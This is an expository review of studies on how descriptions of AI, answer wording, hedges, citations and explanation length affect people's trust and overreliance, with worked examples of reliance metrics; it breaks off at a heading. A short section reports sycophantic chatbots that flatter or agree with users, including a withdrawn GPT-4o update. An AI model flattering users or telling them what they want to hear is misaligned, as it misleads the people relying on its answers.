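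Earlier experiments used no real system, just as a drug trial gives some patients a sugar pill. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words online. They told one group that the difficulty would adjust to their mistakes, and another that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty accordingly. A control group expected no adjustment. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

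The people who thought the puzzles were tracking their mistakes had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group, and rated it higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating, though people told either story were more likely than the control group to agree that the puzzles had adapted well. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam support, and this time the story raised their ratings of their own performance. The stories did not significantly change how many puzzles people got wrong in either experiment.

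An expectation does not always survive even brief use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and a clicking task. The students did the task once with the plain mouse, once with supposed AI that predicted and smoothed their movements, and once with supposed AI that read signals from a sensor under their other hand. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the AI story believable.

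The students' expectations rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for each supposed AI mouse on a seven-point scale. Their speed, accuracy, and ratings of effort and usability did not change significantly. In interviews, however, many praised the predictive mouse as smoother or faster. One said, "I didn't have to make such large hand movements". Nobody suspected a trick, even when the researchers asked about deception.

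Familiarity may explain why the ratings did not change. Most people know how a mouse should feel and see at once whether each click hit its target, whereas someone solving word puzzles cannot tell how many they would have solved without help. But with only 28 students, the mouse experiment could have missed a small effect.

It is hard to talk people out of expecting AI to help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), another experiment with sham AI, participants expected to perform better with the AI whether its description was positive or negative. This result can be reconciled with the effect of underselling in Morabito's experiment, since people may expect any AI to be useful and still believe that GPT-5 is cleverer than GPT-3.5.

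Descriptions can also change beliefs about a system's motives. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) studied people using a mental health chatbot. Beforehand, the researchers told some that the chatbot was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*. All the participants used the same chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.

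Most people who were told the chatbot was caring agreed afterwards, and they rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the other groups did. The warning was much less persuasive, as only 24% of people told that the chatbot would try to manipulate them into buying its service thought it was malicious. The descriptions also made conversations grow more positive among people who expected a caring chatbot and more negative among those who expected manipulation. A chatbot that adapts to the user may then behave more as the user expected, so some of the difference in ratings could reflect real differences in what people experienced.

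### Descriptions that lower trust

Saying that AI was involved in producing advice can make people trust it less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants read identical medical advice and were told that it came from a doctor, an AI or both. Those who thought an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, judged the advice less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. If the advice was good, the label pushed them towards relying on it too little.

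In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 people from a panel that represents American adults. Half read three short news items about AI, covering language models, software that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots as romantic partners. The other half read about non-AI scientific findings in the same three areas. All participants then said how much they trusted each advance.

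People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. In medicine, differences in how excited people felt accounted for about half of the gap.

This does not show that news about AI makes people trust AI less. Every participant read some news, so nobody can say whether the AI stories raised or lowered trust from its earlier level. The paired stories also differed in more than whether they involved AI. The dating story without AI was about the brain chemistry of love. A reader could believe that research and dislike the idea of a chatbot partner without having any general view of AI.

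A description can also make a system seem more human without making its answers seem more reliable. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video or none. The videos were nearly identical except for one part, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

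People who saw the companion video attributed more thoughts, feelings and other mental capacities to language models, but trusted the models' answers less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale). Advertisers may therefore need different messages to make people fond of a chatbot than to make people believe it.

### From a good opinion to a wrong answer

An inflated opinion of an AI does harm when someone acts on it. Psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, whose work Axios also describes, found that people doing a simulated diagnosis task followed an AI's mistaken advice and kept making the same mistakes when they no longer had its help. But that result alone does not show that a description given beforehand caused either behavior.

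Accuracy figures are the descriptions most likely to affect what people accept. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2019) told people how accurate a model had been on data not used to train it, then let them see how accurate it was in practice. They asked participants how much they trusted the model and counted how often participants changed their own predictions to match it. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on the observed one.

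If a higher figure makes people follow a model more often, they will also follow more of its mistakes, unless they can tell which answers are wrong. Seeing the model's results gives them a chance to correct a false claim. The editor with the detector might never get that chance, because nobody tells her which freelancers used ChatGPT.

Vaguer labels have had mixed effects. In *AI Washing*, Leffrang and Mueller (2023) ran two experiments in which participants earned money for good estimates. A label that suggested expertise made people follow a human's advice more. Labels on algorithms changed people's stated opinions of them, but not how closely people followed their advice. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 participants in which adding the word "learning" made people use algorithms more. The word "AI" alone doesn't indicate how often a system is right, but "learning"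 was meant to convey that the algorithm's predictions were getting more precise, which gives people a reason to follow it.

A description can also reduce reliance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short pieces, on topics such as a favourite food, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some of them first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance of religion and work. The researchers had made the chart from the model's answers to survey questions.

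The AI wrote 24% of the finished text for people who saw the chart before anything else about values, and 36% for people who saw no chart. In two other versions of the experiment, participants were asked about their own values before seeing the chart, and the AI's share did not fall significantly in either. The evidence is also a little weaker than it looks, because the main statistical test treats each person's two pieces as if different people had written them.

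Less AI text is a good result for a personal essay, but it is not the same as less overreliance. A suggestion about someone's favourite food is rarely wrong in the way a false cancellation clause is. People who ignore more suggestions may also be ignoring good and bad ones alike.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people accept wrong answers. In a second study, they recruited 604 new people and again showed the videos to all but one group. Everyone answered eight obscure questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with an answer from a supposed AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

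People agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The group averages ranged from 74.4% for the tool video to 76.6% for the companion video, and the differences were not significant. The companion video had again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not clearly change how often they accepted Theta's answers. The researchers did not test agreement with the wrong answers separately for each video.

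The machine video had one potentially useful effect. Everyone agreed less with answers that contradicted themselves, but agreement fell more among people who had seen the machine video, from 87% to 57%. The video seems to have made people more alert to visible faults in an answer. But it gave them no information about whether diving at Port Royal was really possible, so it could not help them spot a wrong answer that was consistent.

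Four of these experiments followed people from a description through to some kind of use:

| Experiment | Did the description change expectations or beliefs? | Did the change last through use? | Did people accept more wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Yes | Apparently, but it shrank | Not measured |
| Kosch and colleagues | Yes, for some descriptions | Yes, for some descriptions | Not measured |
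| von Felten and colleagues | Yes | Not in the ratings | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No clear change in overall agreement, with half the answers wrong |

Chen's result is reassuring about companion messages, but it may not carry over to accuracy claims. A claim of 98% accuracy bears directly on whether to believe a chatbot's answer, while being a good companion has little to do with knowing the rules on diving. A better test would give each group the same right and wrong answers, vary only the advertised accuracy, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

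The stakes could also change the result. Kosch told Axios that people might be more careless when they think an AI is helping them drive. Axios also reports that Kosch's work shows people take more risks when they believe an AI is supporting them. A false description of an AI can therefore harm people by making them less attentive, even if they never accept a wrong answer from it.

### Who is most easily influenced

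Descriptions can influence even people who are familiar with technology. Nearly all of the participants in von Felten and colleagues' study were students in science and technology subjects, yet the AI label raised their expectations by about two points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that descriptions have the most influence on people who know least about AI, but in the landing-page experiment, people who used chatbots often or felt comfortable with them were not measurably less affected by the description.

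Knowing AI's weaknesses may matter more than using it often. Gao and colleagues measured several kinds of AI literacy among the participants who saw the chart of values. Those who knew more about AI's limitations let it write less of their text, but those who only used AI more did not. This is a correlation in one small study, and cautious people may be more likely to learn about AI's faults. Still, it suggests that tests of whether literacy training reduces overreliance should check whether people have learned where a system fails, not just how to operate it.

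## How the wording and form of an answer change trust

Someone who has heard no claims about an AI system still has to judge its answers, often by little more than how they read. Fluent prose, a detailed explanation, a confident tone and links are reasonable signs that a human writer knows the subject, because producing them usually takes some knowledge. But a language model can produce all of them even when its answer is wrong.

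### Medical answers that read well

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, compared how people rate medical advice from doctors and from a language model. Their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the full design. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same ones. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. By their judgements, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low. Low accuracy roughly means that most of the four said "maybe" or "no".

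Ninety-six people each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor or from the model, without knowing which:

| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) | Understood the answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.97 |

The low-accuracy answers scored a little higher than the doctors' answers on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. When another 98 people tried to guess who had written each answer, they were right about half the time.

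Fluency might explain these ratings, but length does not, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. One doctor used long, tangled sentences with misspellings such as "circulaiton" to tell a football player how to tape his fingers, while the model answered the same player in a few tidy sentences. According to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, doctors usually answer on such forums as volunteers and may not be doing their best work.

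The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it sounds, because the physicians who graded the AI answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians graded both sets without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the model and the doctors. Some of the "low accuracy" AI answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' answers. The first two rows of the table are stronger evidence. Participants called 95% of the better AI answers valid and 87% of the worse ones, so they hardly noticed a difference that the graders thought was large.

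### Explanations and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. It compares their performance with that of the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence is the probability the model gives to the option it picks. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

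In the first experiment, 122 people read questions along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The internal confidence of the three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence could therefore help identify doubtful answers, but very little of that information reached readers.

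Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The size of that error may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to easier questions would naturally guess too high.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. A medium version added a brief reason, and a long one had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People's confidence rose as the explanations got longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on this task was 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one.

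Models may write convincing explanations partly because of how they produce them. In the multiple-choice tests, the model picked an answer before it was asked to explain it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports that answer. They also suspect that training may reward convincing explanations, because developers often train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The researchers did not test either idea.

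### "I'm not sure, but..."

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people accept an answer. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

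The effect shrinks when people have more information to judge by. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers, with links, from what they thought was an AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems", to a random half of the answers.

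The first-person hedge reduced how often people agreed with the system from 80.9% to 74.8%, and raised the share of questions they got right from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same directions, which were not significant. The improvement came from questions that the system got wrong:

| What participants saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
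|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but..." | 89% | 40% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 90% | 48% |

Even with the first-person hedge, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They did much worse on those questions than people without AI.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so whether an answer had a hedge was unrelated to whether it was right. The hedges seem to have worked by making people warier in general. When the system gave a wrong answer *without* a hedge, people in the first-person group got 44% of questions right, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. But the first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

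Random hedges would also be a poor idea for a more accurate system. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about four points when the system was right and raised it by about eight when it was wrong. If those effects held for a system that was right nine times in ten, hedging 100 answers would lose people about three correct answers and gain them less than one. (Kim and colleagues did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, so the figures are rough.)

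### Citations that nobody opens

A citation makes an answer look checkable, even if nobody checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got links taken at random from other people's questions. The researchers found the relevant links by searching the web for pages that matched what ChatGPT had already written, so even those were not really sources for the answers.

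Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

In Ding and colleagues' main analysis, relevant citations raised trust ratings by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, which is plausible but not established, because they do not report whether the 0.13-point increase differs reliably from zero.

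It is also odd that random citations did any worse than relevant ones, because the two looked identical unless people moved the mouse over a citation's number to see where it led. People did this for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had citations. Part of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis makes such differences look more reliable than they are, because it treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

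People who checked the citations tended to trust the answer less. When someone had checked an answer's random citations, trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. Doubtful people may be more likely to check, so checking may not be what lowered their trust.

Some people treat the list of links itself as evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, more participants said they used the linked sources than clicked on any link. One participant explained that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

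### Agreement and flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they seem to want to hear, whether or not it is true. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people trusted a sycophantic model less than a standard one. One group answered factual questions with a version of ChatGPT set up to be sycophantic, and another group used the standard version. After a period of compulsory use, participants could choose whether to keep using the model. Those with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it, and their behavior also showed less trust. However, they could check its answers, and it is easier to notice when a chatbot endorses a wrong date than when it endorses a bad business plan.

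The tone of the agreement also affects trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, varied whether a model complimented the user and whether it adapted to the user's opinions. Agreeing with the user made a complimentary model seem less authentic and lowered trust, but it made a neutral model seem more authentic and raised trust.

Obvious flattery may make people wary, while the same agreement in a neutral tone may gain their trust. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable". A developer that tried to fix such a model by removing only the compliments could leave it agreeing just as often, with people trusting it more.

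Agreement may also explain a smaller effect found by Ding and colleagues, whose participants rated answers about 0.3 points higher when the questions were political. The researchers suspect that people word political questions to fit their beliefs and so get answers they like, but they did not measure whether the answers matched the participants' views.

### When the wording is informative

A confident tone would be a good reason to trust an answer if the system used it only when it was likely to be right. Readers who trusted confident answers more would then have what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, because the system's reliability would be causing their trust.

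Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's confidence. In their second experiment, people read explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording matched throughout.

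The matched wording did not help people choose better answers. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but most did not know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time. Hedges did improve answers in Kim and colleagues' study, perhaps because participants could act on them by searching the web.

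The wording of an answer also can't give a reader more information than the model's confidence contains. A model that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use that figure to find the mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that this inability to separate right answers from wrong ones is the main weakness of current models. On realistic factual questions, their confidence typically has an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. By the paper's calculation, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

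### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test contains factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm also publishes a net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, it gives a fuller picture of two of these models:

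| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

A reader who read Fable's 69% as the share of its answers that were wrong would overestimate its errors threefold. The questions are also harder than those most people ask, because the firm removed ones that had become too easy for the models.

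Fable answered more questions correctly, but an answer from Carbon was more likely to be right. Excluding partial answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered, and Fable about 76%. Someone who reads equally confident answers from the two models cannot tell from the wording that Carbon's is more reliable.

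## How well people match their reliance to accuracy

Many attempts to reduce overreliance change only how willing people are to accept answers in general, without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To detect this, researchers need to measure both the share of right answers a person accepts and the share of wrong answers they accept. The difference between these shares measures discrimination, meaning how much more readily the person accepts an answer when it is right.

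### What a warning does to 100 answers

Suppose an AI system gives three users the same 100 answers, and 80 are right. The first user accepts every answer, the second has read a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and the third has an aid that helps her spot bad answers.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Gap | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 points | 20 |
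| Has read a warning | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 0 points | 26 |
| Has a useful aid | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 65 points | 10 |

The last column adds the wrong answers accepted to the right answers rejected. A researcher who counted only accepted wrong answers would conclude that the warning worked, because overreliance fell from 20 answers to 18. But underreliance rose from none to eight. The warned user rejects one answer in ten whether it is right or wrong, so she does no better than if she rejected a tenth of the answers at random. Her caution does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be the case when the question is about a drug dose, but it is unlikely in a pub quiz.

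Real users tend to fall somewhere between these cases. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people's final answers agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 right answers (97%) and 9 of its 13 wrong ones (69%), though 13 wrong answers are too few to make the second percentage precise. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, participants also followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, but they still accepted 62% of the wrong ones.

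Agreement can also overstate reliance, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and ask again. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes newer scoring methods that need both answers because they measure whether the advice changed the person's mind. But committing to an answer first makes people think, so someone who asks a chatbot before trying the question may accept more wrong answers than these experiments suggest.

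### What trust questionnaires miss

A question like "How much do you trust this system?" produces a single score, which cannot show a gap between two rates. The warned user would probably report less trust than the user who accepts everything, and a researcher who saw only their questionnaires might conclude that the warned user had become more discerning.

Questionnaires are not very good at predicting overreliance either. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), nothing that undergraduates reported before a task predicted how much they would overrely on a chatbot. The trust they reported afterwards correlated with overreliance (*r* = 0.44), but this accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between students. The correlation also doesn't show whether trust led students to accept more wrong answers or accepting many answers led them to report more trust.

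### Accepting too many answers, or the wrong ones

Counting accepted wrong answers can also wrongly suggest that a user relied on the AI too much. Of the warned user's 26 mistakes, 18 were wrong answers she accepted, but she would have scored higher by following the AI every time, which suggests that she relied on it too little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare three scores:

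- *R* is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the person and uses it perfectly.
- *Rᵐ* is the ideal decision-maker's score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does, though still free to choose the best cases.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

Guo and colleagues call *R* − *Rᵐ* reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Rᵐ* − *B* is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.

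The 100 answers show how this works. Assume that the questions are yes-or-no, that each user initially disagrees with the AI on all of them, and that the ideal decision-maker could get every one right. The losses, in answers, are then:

| User | Follows the AI | Score (*B*) | Best score at that reliance level (*Rᵐ*) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 times | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
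| Has read a warning | 90 times | 74 | 90 | 10 | 16 |
| Has a useful aid | 82 times | 90 | 98 | 2 | 8 |

The warning brought the user closer to following the AI the right number of times, which is 80. But her score fell because she chose blindly which answers to reject. The top row shows zero discrimination loss for the user who accepts everything, even though she does not discriminate at all. Because she makes no selection, the method counts her whole loss as reliance loss. A low discrimination loss therefore does not always mean that someone can tell good advice from bad, so it helps to report the two acceptance rates as well.

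Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more than was ideal, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so persuading them to trust it less would have helped little.

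In another study, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling them the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. This is a little surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps people who knew how good the AI was overruled it only when they felt sure. But the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done best to follow it nearly every time.

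### A trial of three interventions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o on 400 Americans recruited online. Each participant answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered once alone and again after seeing the advice. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

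A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth got an "implicit answer", an argument that supported one option without naming it, so they had to work out which.

When people's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, they switched to it this often:

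| Form of the advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With an implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly less likely to accept wrong advice. They also seem to have made people less likely to accept right advice, though those drops were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice, measured as a ratio (1.62, against 1.17 for plain advice).

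That result is encouraging but fragile, because its *p*-value was 0.04 and it was the only one of 12 comparisons of this ratio to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. No intervention improved the balance on the jellybean jars. An identical disclaimer under every answer cannot indicate which answers are wrong, so it can help only by making people check. That may work for a logic puzzle, where everything they need is on the page, but people can't count the jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

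Participants also could not use their own confidence as a guide. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice.

The implicit answer is a type of design called cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think, for example by delaying the AI's suggestion or asking for their own answer first. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on nutrition decisions in 2021, using AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which added friction worked. In their own trial, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice. But relative to their first attempt, people given implicit answers spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice as the control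 group did, and some seem to have ignored the advice because working out the number was too much trouble.

Simply urging people to be suspicious of AI may make them perform worse. TRR 318, a German research programme, reports two experiments by its members Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that deteriorated during the task. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to harm it.

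Paying people to be accurate helped only a little in an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. A cash incentive raised accuracy among people using AI from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% reached by people without AI. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions, so these figures can't be used to estimate how AI affects accuracy in general. But the small gain from the incentive suggests that people accept wrong answers for reasons other than a lack of motivation.

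### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested online whether teaching people about AI's limits helps them. They studied 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then tried eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong.

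| Group | Accepted wrong suggestions | Rejected right suggestions | Gap between acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% | 25 points |
| AI-literacy text | 48.7% | 36.8% | 14 points |

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The seven-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the increase in right suggestions that students rejected was significant. The lesson seems to have made students more cautious but no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

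This study does not establish whether teaching AI literacy works. With so few students, the results are compatible with the text having cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. Students also spent an average of only 4.3 minutes reading the text, and they did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group did.

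The researchers also excluded five students who had read the AI-literacy text in under 30 seconds, so the students left in that group were probably more careful on average. Across the whole sample, students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions and rejected more right ones. Some of the group's extra rejections may therefore be due to the exclusions rather than the text.

### Does experience correct trust?

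People ought to learn things from experience that they can't learn from a four-minute text. Software developers are a good test because they use AI for hours at a time and can run the code it writes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task.

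The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

These developers could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They were also selective about AI's output, accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They may have judged the code well but misjudged whether the whole process saved time. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare their impression with. Nate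 Rush, one of the researchers, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the misperception.

The slowdown no longer describes current AI coding tools. In a second experiment, which started in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. With AI, those ten took an estimated 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the real gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

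A developer who believed in a 20% saving throughout 2025 would have been badly wrong early in the year and might have been about right by the end, without having learned anything. Someone who gave up on AI coding tools for good after reading about the first trial would have ended up underestimating them.

Self-reported gains from AI have remained high. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. The 2025 trial may have taught them to estimate more accurately, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey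 is weak evidence about technical workers in general.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated in October 2026 that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The staff could still be right, since faster individuals need not make a whole company faster by the same factor. But METR treated their estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

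Experts don't always use good advice well. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that in three of the conditions tested, tutors were wrong more often than online crowdworkers when the AI was right. Knowing about AI may not help people judge their own work with it, either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and AI-literate people overestimated it the most.

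### Why experience teaches slowly

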